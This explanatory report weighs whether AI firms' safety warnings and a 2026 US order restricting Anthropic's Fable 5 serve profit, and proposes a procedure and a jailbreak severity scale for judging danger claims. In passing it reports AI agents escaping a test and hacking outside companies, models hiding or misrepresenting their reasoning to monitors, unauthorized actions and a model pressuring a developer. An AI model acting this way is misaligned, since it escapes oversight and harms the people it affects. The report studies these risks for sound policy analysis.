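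On the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Rumours of the discovery had circulated over the weekend. Shares in security companies jumped, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%. The threat to encryption gave investors a reason to buy these shares, which a six-week delay in training a model would not have done. Anthropic's own rise may have had the same cause. If so, it would still support the idea that danger advertises a model, because the discovery was both alarming and impressive, but it wouldn't show that investors rewarded the delay.

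Alphabet also rose 7.4%, adding around $300 billion to its market value. Its stake in Anthropic would have gained about $26 billion that day, so more than nine-tenths of the rise came from something else. Investors might have been relieved that a competitor was slowing down, or technology shares might have risen generally.

Investors might like a delay for ordinary reasons. 정 mentions greater trust in the company and bargain hunting after the previous week's fall. Another possible reason is that Anthropic can use computers it doesn't need for training to serve paying customers. Peterson cites a report that Anthropic owes at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade, roughly 80% of which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

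The timing is also evidence against a plan to profit from the announcement. Anthropic set the price of its shares on 18 November, 12 days before the announcement. If the company had expected the delay to raise its value, it could have announced the delay first and sold the same shares for more. Founders and employees who kept their shares became richer on paper, but neither the company nor the shareholders who sold at $83 made money from the rise.

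### Amazon's two roles

Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report that led to the June order, had more at stake in it than any other outsider.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic by June, Herrera and Nolan report. At the May valuation, the 14.7% stake projected in Anthropic's filing would have been worth about $140 billion, so each 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $1.4 billion. Anthropic had also promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to the Miami Herald. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter.

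Two analysts gave Roytburg cynical explanations for why Amazon would endanger its investment in Anthropic. David Linthicum noted that Amazon competes with Anthropic and sells rival models through its Bedrock service, so it "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe thought that Amazon, which was behind in building the best model, would not suffer much if the leader had a setback. Amazon had also invested in OpenAI, and customers who left Fable 5 for another model on Bedrock would still be paying Amazon.

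These interests are real but look much smaller than the opposing ones. Amazon's own models were not close enough to Fable 5 to win most of its customers. OpenAI and Google, which also compete with Amazon in other ways, were the most likely to gain. Jassy's warning also fits the cynical reading poorly, because it covered every company's frontier models, not just one competitor's.

Amazon was more likely trying to protect its cloud business, which serves banks and government agencies. If it had kept quiet about a way around Fable 5's safeguards and someone had then used it in an attack, the damage to that business could have been far greater than a dip in the value of its stake. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. It stayed out of the later negotiations, and it isn't known whether Jassy expected anything as drastic as an export ban.

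Nobody has named the other companies that called officials around the same time. If they turn out to be Anthropic's direct competitors, the suspicion that rivals encouraged the order would be much stronger.

### Officials and political money

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to the president, is the official with the best-known AI investments. In November 2025 the New York Times counted at least 449 stakes that Sacks or his firm, Craft Ventures, held in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers.

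Sacks defended the action against Anthropic in mid-June. Two weeks later, when the government limited GPT-5.6, he warned that restricting access to American models went against Trump's strategy: "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." His second position fits his investments, since someone who owns parts of hundreds of companies that build on AI models would want those models widely available. His defense of the action against Anthropic doesn't fit them in any obvious way and is easier to explain by his long quarrel with the company. But with a portfolio that broad, almost any policy would help some of his companies and hurt others.

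Lutnick signed the order and Bessent received Jassy's warning, but neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan identify an investment through which either man would have gained. At least one official was openly indifferent to Anthropic's investors. In a post written after the order and quoted by Euronext, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said some things were more important than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

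Election spending shows what the companies wanted before the government restricted any model. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours light national rules and opposes separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

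More of the money therefore backed less regulation. This fits the theory that the industry mainly tries to weaken rules, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies as a group were frightening the public to get rules passed. Anthropic is the exception, and its $20 million would be expected from a sincerely worried company and also from one that wants rules its competitors would find harder to meet.

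Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main fund supporting Trump, in the second half of 2025. A few months later, the administration sent an order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. OpenAI's willingness to cooperate is enough to explain the difference without the donation, and OpenAI still faced the restriction.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI models run on, has lobbied mostly about the limits on selling its chips to China. It also favours open models, and people familiar with the August meetings on the framework told Axios that open models came up there. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, so it has little to gain from rules that leave a few large companies in charge.

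### Who gains from the open-weight exemption

The August framework exempts the models most likely to take customers from the leading closed developers, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of these models. Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) reports that running a standard set of tests cost about $2,400 with Kimi K3 and $5,600 with Fable 5.

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, also compiled the price changes from 15 to 17 July, around Kimi K3's release.

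| Company | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (contract on a cryptocurrency exchange) | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (contract on a cryptocurrency exchange) | −5.0% |
| Alphabet | −6.5% |
| Nvidia | −4.6% |
| MiniMax | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | −35.1% |

These are price changes, not abnormal returns, and Taboga warns against treating them as effects of the release. At the time, companies were reporting earnings, investors were reassessing chip makers, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared again. But the pattern is suggestive, because Zhipu and MiniMax, which also publish open models, lost far more than the American developers did. Zhipu's percentage loss over those days was slightly larger than its gain on the Monday after the June order.

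Taboga's explanation is that customers pay for reliable servers, software that works with what they already have, and a supplier they trust with their data, as well as for the model. Large American companies can offer these things even when a free model is nearly as good. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a while because it couldn't serve them all.

The exemption therefore hurts the closed developers, but perhaps not much. That makes it weaker evidence against capture than it first appears, since a company may not bother to fight competition it expects to survive.

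A narrower version of the theory could still be right, in which the framework favours Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over another closed developer that is about to reach the frontier. Those three commented on the draft, and a newcomer may not even know the rules. The advantage is small, though, because a company with enough money to train such a model can withstand a 30-day delay.

The exemption suits Nvidia much better than it suits the closed developers. Taboga found that demand for AI chips did not fall in the 18 months after DeepSeek R1, even though people used open models far more. The exemption also suits Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which can keep releasing models without a review while their American competitors wait for one. Few people would conclude that the White House set out to help Chinese companies, and Nvidia's gain is no better proof of what officials intended.

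## What critics, insiders and independent researchers say

The financial evidence doesn't establish anyone's motives, so much of the public argument is about whom to believe. A warning deserves more weight if the person giving it has worked with the models, loses something by speaking, and said the same thing before it was profitable to say. Hardly anyone in this dispute meets all three conditions.

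### Amodei's call for a slowdown

By September the dispute had spread from Fable 5 to the whole industry. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". Within days Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down.

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. His second was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

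He proposed that each company give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

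Amodei has long feared AI but has only recently supported slowing it down. He wrote that the pause some people proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His reason for changing his mind is coherent, but he changed it when his company was ahead. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Next Web points out that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares that same week.

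Sceptics could also quote Amodei's statement in the essay that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone loses customers, but a leading company can keep its lead if its rivals slow down too.

### The case that the warnings are self-serving

Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks objected to what the companies wanted in return. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. Product liability law makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Sacks wrote that insisting on their own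 regulatory framework would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Erickson, who quotes this in The Alpena News, agrees with Sacks about capture. Erickson also thinks Amodei wants the government present when competitors discuss how fast each will move, because they would otherwise risk violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. If so, the agreement Sacks recommends may be illegal without the government help he opposes. A single company could slow down legally, but it would have to trust its rivals not to overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting even though everyone would be better off cooperating.

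Erickson himself points out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic and both finance groups that warn about AI. Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, by Erickson's account, and his foundation gave Coxon a scholarship in 2022. Erickson predicts that if Congress creates an approval process, nonprofits with the same donors will supply its experts. He expects that Anthropic would then pass easily, while start-ups and Meta's open models would suffer.

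These connections are a good reason to ask who chose an evaluator and who pays it. They are weaker evidence of a plan to enrich Anthropic, because some of the donations came first. Tallinn helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed. It seems more likely that he invested in Anthropic because he was worried about AI than that he pretends to be worried because he invested. Anthropic's record on open models is mixed. Willison (2026) notes that the company did not sign a July letter supporting open-weight models, but that it says it has never advocated banning them.

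The left also distrusts the companies, though it wants more regulation than Sacks does. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He concludes that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

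Karpf's criticism is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. A week earlier, in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) had written of the insiders' warnings that "this isn't just marketing hype". He thinks the insiders believe what they say, but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe it. He says nearly all of them belong to the Rationalist community, a movement that has discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines for years. If he is right, their agreement is weaker evidence than their numbers suggest, because people who got an idea from the same few writers are not independent witnesses.

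The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* applies the marketing theory to the government's restrictions in June. It calls them "a coup for the AI industry", arguing that customers will want a product that the government thinks nobody should have. It also warns that an authoritarian government could use its control over releases to change what models tell people about politics. This warning is about how such control could be used, since the demands that officials are known to have made in June concerned security and access.

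The Stimson Center takes a similar view of access controls. It thinks Anthropic probably acted in good faith, but that restricted releases set a precedent. A less well-meaning company could later cite safety when it decides who may use AI and what answers they get. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. This objection doesn't depend on motives and would apply even if the danger were real. A government that accepted both the danger and the objection would have to set time limits on its restrictions and publish the rules for them.

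### The critics' own interests

Sacks and his firm have held hundreds of AI investments, and his position has shifted. In June he defended an order that made Anthropic obtain a licence for its models, and in September he argued that liability and market pressure provided enough discipline. He could argue that an emergency order differs from a permanent approval system. But liability works only when a victim can trace the harm to a product, and it is very hard to tell which AI model, if any, a hacker used.

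*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) investigates who is attacking people who warn about AI. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling these people a doomsday cult or criticising METR. All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry political groups such as Leading the Future.

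Johnston clearly sides with the people giving the warnings, and his evidence doesn't prove that their critics coordinated. A resignation that got this much attention would have set off a burst of criticism without coordination. He also found critics with no known ties to the industry, and he concedes that groups warning about AI are well funded too. His analysis does show that both sides have money and political connections. Discounting everyone with an interest would therefore leave very few witnesses, so it is better to check what they say.

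### Scott Alexander's reply

The most thorough reply to the sceptics is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog. It addresses three theories about the companies' warnings: that they advertise the product, that they distract people from everyday harms such as plagiarism, and that they are meant to produce rules that keep out competitors. Alexander calls all three "clearly false" and gives three arguments.

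He first argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% said that AI safety research should have a higher priority.

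Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and have both campaigned about the danger since 2023. Hinton left Google to do so. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander notes that he runs a $3 billion AI company.

The survey doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because company staff weren't asked the same question. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer, and a list of famous people who are worried is not a fair sample. But Alexander only needs to show that experts can reach these fears without a company's profits at stake, and his evidence is more than enough. Erickson objects that some independent researchers depend on donors with shares in Anthropic, but that can't explain the concern of more than half of a large group of conference speakers.

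The second argument is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, debated the risk from superintelligence with others concerned about it. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he hoped organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

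This is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says, because he could not have planned in 2013 to raise the price of shares that didn't exist until 2021. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. By Alexander's own account, Brockman cared about other things in 2017, and he still helps run OpenAI.

Sincerity also doesn't rule out self-interest. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, discusses people who think they are building something that could destroy the world and carry on at full speed. He summarises their reasoning as follows: powerful AI is dangerous, they are the good guys, and they should therefore build it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, and denies that this means rushing to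 build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the strategy works better for the leading company. Someone who believes this has a safety reason for almost everything a profit-seeking company would do anyway, including raising money and winning customers. Outsiders can therefore learn little about his motives from Anthropic's growth, and more from cases where safety and profit conflict.

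Alexander's third argument is that if the plots were real, "they would be incredibly dumb." Events since June mostly support him. Anyone who thinks the warnings are advertising has to explain why Anthropic would encourage the fear that led the government to take its newest products off the market. Erickson mentions a CNBC report that Anthropic planned to list the public backlash against AI as a risk in its share filing, and it would be strange for the company to stir up that backlash on purpose. The warnings have also failed badly as a distraction, because within days of Coxon's resignation Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI.

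The capture theory holds up best against this argument. Companies sometimes make bad plans, so a foolish plan could still be a real one. Alexander refutes a conspiracy, but Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists explains how self-serving rules can arise without one. A company can be sincerely worried, believe that audits would help, and never look closely at liability, which would cost it more.

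Alexander also has a stake in the argument, though not a known financial one. Two weeks later, he argued in *Against SURA* (2026) that if the world can't agree on a pause, the companies that take safety seriously should be as far ahead as possible. That view gives him a reason to defend Anthropic's reputation. But readers can check the 2013 discussion and the survey for themselves.

### From AI in general to one model

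All this evidence is about AI in general, but the government restricted particular models. The survey covered the risk of human extinction or something equally permanent, not whether criminals could use a model on sale in 2026 to break into a bank. A researcher's estimate of extinction risk therefore doesn't show whether they would consider Fable 5 harmless or want it withdrawn because of what it could do to hospital computers.

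The two main parties to the June dispute each took a position on Fable 5 that their general views on AI would not suggest. Amodei had worried about AI for 13 years, yet his company judged Fable 5 safe enough to sell and objected when the government disagreed. The Trump administration called the same model a national security threat, but three months later Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax.

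If many informed people expect AI to become very dangerous, it is more plausible that some model will eventually be too dangerous to release, so models are worth testing. But this general worry doesn't show which model that will be. It may even make people's warnings about individual models less reliable, since those who expect a disaster may see signs of one too early. Alexander writes that Amodei was "anxious to the point of paranoia" at OpenAI and constantly insisted that the company's work was too dangerous to release. This supports the claim that he is sincere. But OpenAI held back GPT-2 while Amodei worked there, and the harm it feared did not visibly occur. Sincere warnings about nearly every model do little to help listeners pick out the dangerous one.

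### What employees say

Employees of AI companies know more about the models than outside commentators do, and on 28 July hundreds of them published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of that day's signatory list, posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. All the signatories worked at companies building frontier AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

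According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, in case that becomes necessary. It doesn't call for a pause. The signatories disagree about much else, but they believe that the leading companies are close to automating such research and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

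Most of the signatories risked little by signing the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and several other senior figures signed too, and that OpenAI endorsed the aim. The anonymous signatories at least weren't seeking publicity. The letter is good evidence that worry about the speed of AI research is common inside the companies and not confined to their public relations departments. But people chose whether to sign, so it can't show what share of employees agree. The signatories also didn't claim that any existing model is too dangerous to release.

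People who resign give up more. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too, while Erickson stresses that Coxon had been at Anthropic for at most four months. Both can be right, because employees usually earn their shares over several years, and Coxon gave up the chance to earn most of his. His short stay gave him less time to learn about the company, but the sacrifice was still real. The Wall Street Journal published the story 18 minutes before Coxon's post, which Erickson also finds suspicious, but the timing shows only that Coxon had spoken to a reporter in advance, as people who want attention for a resignation often do.

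Later testimony does concern particular models, though the public has not seen them. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

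Mills's sources are the hardest for the advertising theory to explain. They said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were and might put profit ahead of safety. If executives were exaggerating the danger to sell models, one would expect some employees to complain about the exaggeration instead. Because the sources were anonymous, they gained no fame from speaking, and they may have risked their jobs.

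But outsiders can't examine the models or the tests, and people who are alarmed are more likely than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. The sources were also mainly worried about losing control of a model, whereas the June order followed a report about what users could make a model do. Their testimony in November therefore doesn't show that the government was right about Fable 5.

One remedy that some people suggested to Mills would also suit the companies, which would keep their best models to themselves and sell products and services built with them. The Stimson Center's fear about concentrated power would then come true, for reasons many employees sincerely accept. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and several incidents in July support this, because the models involved caused damage during tests.

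### Models the companies held back

On 30 September Google announced its most capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, but gave access only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the company wanted to prevent misuse by hackers and was voluntarily giving the US government early access. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) adds that Google planned to offer the model to AI Ultra subscribers later. In October Google published *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers its trusted-access programme, Fairwind, and testing by outside organisations.

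Google's decision partly supports Anthropic's April claim, since a competitor with its own tests also thought that hacking skill at this level called for a gradual release. But Google's judgment wasn't independent. It had watched what happened to Anthropic in June, had commented on the government's framework in the summer, and had signed Trump's accord the day before the announcement. By then officials expected a restricted launch. Such a launch was also a convenient way to tell customers how good the model was before they could buy it.

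Anthropic held back more than Google did, and press reports often mixed up its decisions. Its six-week delay applied to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a new model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The pause in releases was a separate decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrongly describes the six weeks as a delay to a release.

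| What Anthropic held back | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks, disclosed around 1 September | Two incidents reported in July, one of them involving Mythos 5 |
| General release of new frontier models | Disclosed on 30 November, no end date | Filters against misuse were not good enough |
| Full use of one model by its own staff | Disclosed on 30 November | More testing and better monitoring |
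| Pretraining of the next model | From November to January at the earliest | Security of the model's weights and better alignment |

Anthropic's summer pause in some AI training followed actual failures, so the company had little choice but to react. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that work on new features stopped. These changes are expensive, but a company that wanted only to protect its reputation might have made them too.

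The six-week delay is harder to dismiss in that way, because Amodei said no particular incident had caused it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about three months at the previous year's pace. Anthropic will probably lose less than that, because it can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

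The delay also partly meets Sacks's demand that the companies slow down without asking for anything. Anthropic slowed down without an antitrust waiver or a promise from its rivals, but it asked for new legislation in the same essay, so Sacks could still describe the delay as a way to get the rules it wants.

The paused releases are the best evidence that Anthropic will lose money when it considers a particular model dangerous. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) made the pause the main news of the day, but Amodei had mentioned it only as an example in an essay of more than 4,000 words. Anthropic would have named the product if it had wanted to advertise it as forbidden.

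Even so, the public has only Anthropic's word that the models were otherwise ready and that pretraining would have started in November. A company behind schedule could describe an ordinary delay as caution. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'. If the company lets them publish what they find, they could tell the public whether caution was the reason for the delay.

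## How to judge a danger claim fairly

Outside evaluators can only test a danger claim if someone has said what would count for it and against it. The marginal-risk method that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024 does much of this, but it covers only the danger. A government that restricts a model also has to weigh what the restriction costs and treat companies alike. A fuller procedure has nine steps:

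1. State the harm and who would cause it.
2. Fix the baseline.
3. Measure uplift with the safeguards on and off.
4. Estimate the marginal risk.
5. Count the costs of the restriction.
6. Compare narrower measures.
7. Disclose every party's interests.
8. Apply one threshold to all comparable models.
9. Set an end date and allow an appeal.

### The harm and the baseline

A danger claim is testable if it names an attacker, a target, a method and a period. An example is the claim that, within six months, a ransomware gang with no exploit writers of its own will use the model to break into fully patched hospital networks. The claim that a model is "a national security threat" names none of these, so nobody can test it. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to describe the attackers' resources too, because a lone hacker and a state work differently. They also complain that researchers often lump together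 separate threats, such as finding software flaws and writing malware.

Anyone who claims a model is too dangerous to release should also say how much risk is acceptable, because no release is free of risk. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the control of AI, and the first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

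The baseline should have a date and include the models an attacker could get, with any filters on. Kapoor and colleagues allow more than one baseline, and the conclusion can depend on which one is used. Fable 5 might look dangerous compared with a world without it. But Anthropic could improve its filter, so officials also needed to know how much more dangerous Fable 5 was with the old filter than with a better one.

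If the baseline moves with every release, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a government allows any model that raises the yearly chance of a major attack by less than one percentage point. Ten models in a row could each add half a point and pass, and the chance would have risen by five points. An analyst can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do on 1 January 2026.

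Later critics accept the method but think that people stop applying it too early. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm an open model will do later, because users can retrain it and remove its protections. It adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline. It proposes agreeing in advance on which changes would require a new test. Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method can't account for risks that nobody has thought of. The July test in which Mythos 5 put pressure on a real developer is a good example of such a risk.

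### Uplift with the safeguards on and off

The best test of uplift gives similar groups of people the same harmful tasks in a closed environment. One group has only the baseline tools, another has the model as customers get it, and a third has the model without safeguards. Suppose the groups complete 10%, 12% and 40% of the tasks. The uplift is then 2 percentage points for an ordinary user and 30 for someone who steals the model or gets past every filter.

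Nearly all the danger in this example depends on how well the safeguards hold, so a fourth group should try to break them. If one attempt in ten succeeds completely and the rest don't help, attackers will complete about 15% of the tasks. If half succeed, they will complete 26%. A government that knows only the 40% figure can't tell these situations apart, and neither can a company that publishes only the 12% figure.

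The tests have limits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the strongest models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model may behave better in the test than afterwards. In computer security, it is often impossible to identify misuse from the request alone, because a criminal and a bank's own engineer may both ask for the flaws in the same program.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

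The June dispute was about one jailbreak, and the two sides had no common way to say how bad it was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the scale it had promised, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes:

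- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score requires output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

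Evaluators add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging tool that let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have given attackers something that, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, even though the model would do exactly the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

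One objection is that Anthropic drafted the scheme by which it would be graded. It had defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. Under the draft, that defence would put the capability gain at or near zero and probably make the finding CJS-0. The big companies helping to write the standard also sell AI models, so they would benefit from lenient grades too.

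This objection is fair, but it doesn't discredit the idea of measuring risk against a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues had argued for that two years earlier, when Anthropic was in no such dispute. The rule that evaluators can't lower a provisional level also works against Anthropic.

The draft's details deserve more suspicion. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's retest were its own, so a company can lower the severity of its next jailbreak by having already released a capable model. Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. If each axis ran from 0 to 4, a public, easy and broad technique with a tiny capability gain would score 13 (1+4+4+4), while a secret technique that gave experts a devastating new ability against a narrow set of targets might score 6 (4+1+1+0). Evaluators could raise the secret technique's level, but the draft doesn't settle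 who decides when a developer and a government disagree.

A neutral body could fix much of this by choosing the comparison models and having evaluators grade each technique without knowing whose model produced it. The scale would still cover only part of the decision, because it doesn't measure what people lose when a model goes offline.

### Danger against delay

Once there is an estimate of uplift, an analyst has to ask how many attackers would use the model and what damage they would do. The simplest version of the sum is

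expected harm from release = (p₁ − p₀) × H

where p₀ is the chance of a major attack if the model stays unavailable, p₁ is the chance if the developer releases it, and H is the damage the attack would do. A delay is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the benefits people lose.

In a hypothetical example, officials are considering delaying a model's release by 30 days. They estimate that a major attack would cause $10 billion in damage, and that releasing the model now would raise the chance of one during those 30 days from 1% to 1.4%. The expected harm from release is therefore 0.4% of $10 billion, or $40 million. A delay would cost two million customers $15 worth of use each, or $30 million in total, and would cost software maintainers $25 million worth of help with repairs. Those losses add up to $55 million, which is more than the expected harm, so releasing the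 model is the better choice.

A third option, a better filter, would remove three-quarters of the added risk and block $10 million worth of harmless work. The table shows the total expected cost of each choice, including any remaining harm, if an attack would do $10 billion or $100 billion of damage.

| Choice | $10 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $40 million | $400 million |
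| Release with a better filter | $20 million | $110 million |
| Withhold for 30 days | $55 million | $55 million |

The filter is best in the first case, and withholding the model is best in the second. So people who agree about what a model can do can still reasonably disagree about withholding it if they disagree about how bad an attack would be.

Officials don't need a precise probability either. In the first case, withholding is better than immediate release only if the model raises the chance of an attack by more than 0.55 percentage points, because 0.55% of $10 billion is $55 million. Officials can ask several forecasters whether the true increase is likely to be above or below that.

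The example assumes that attacks prevented during the 30 days never happen, but attackers may simply wait. If half of them do, the delay prevents only half as much harm. A delay does lasting good only if defenders use the time to fix flaws, which can be hard, as Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws shows. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore say what will be fixed during it.

The sum is also unreliable when the imagined harm is enormous. If someone puts the harm at $100 trillion, an added chance of about one in 1.8 million is enough to justify the $55 million delay, and nobody can measure a chance that small. Anyone could justify any delay by making H larger. Estimates of extreme harm therefore need evidence that the route to that harm is real, such as a test in which the model completed the hardest steps.

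Claims about a model's benefits need evidence too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential and the prospect of a good outcome more than he argues for them. A company that wants to release a model early should have to show who would benefit in the next month, because a 30-day delay would barely affect a cure that the model might help find in ten years.

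### Interests, equal treatment and end dates

Everyone who supplies evidence or takes part in the decision should say what they stand to gain. Amazon, for example, would have had to disclose its stake in Anthropic, its cloud sales to the company and its sales of competing models. Officials should list investments, donations and open disputes with the company, and evaluators should say who pays for their work. These interests should not disqualify anyone, but disclosing them helps others decide which results to check first.

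One threshold for all comparable models means a limit on marginal risk that officials set before they know whose model will cross it. A model with strong safeguards could pass while an equally capable one without them fails. By that standard, open-weight models need at least as much scrutiny as closed ones, although the White House's August framework exempts them. The British committee's list includes stronger safeguards for irreversible release.

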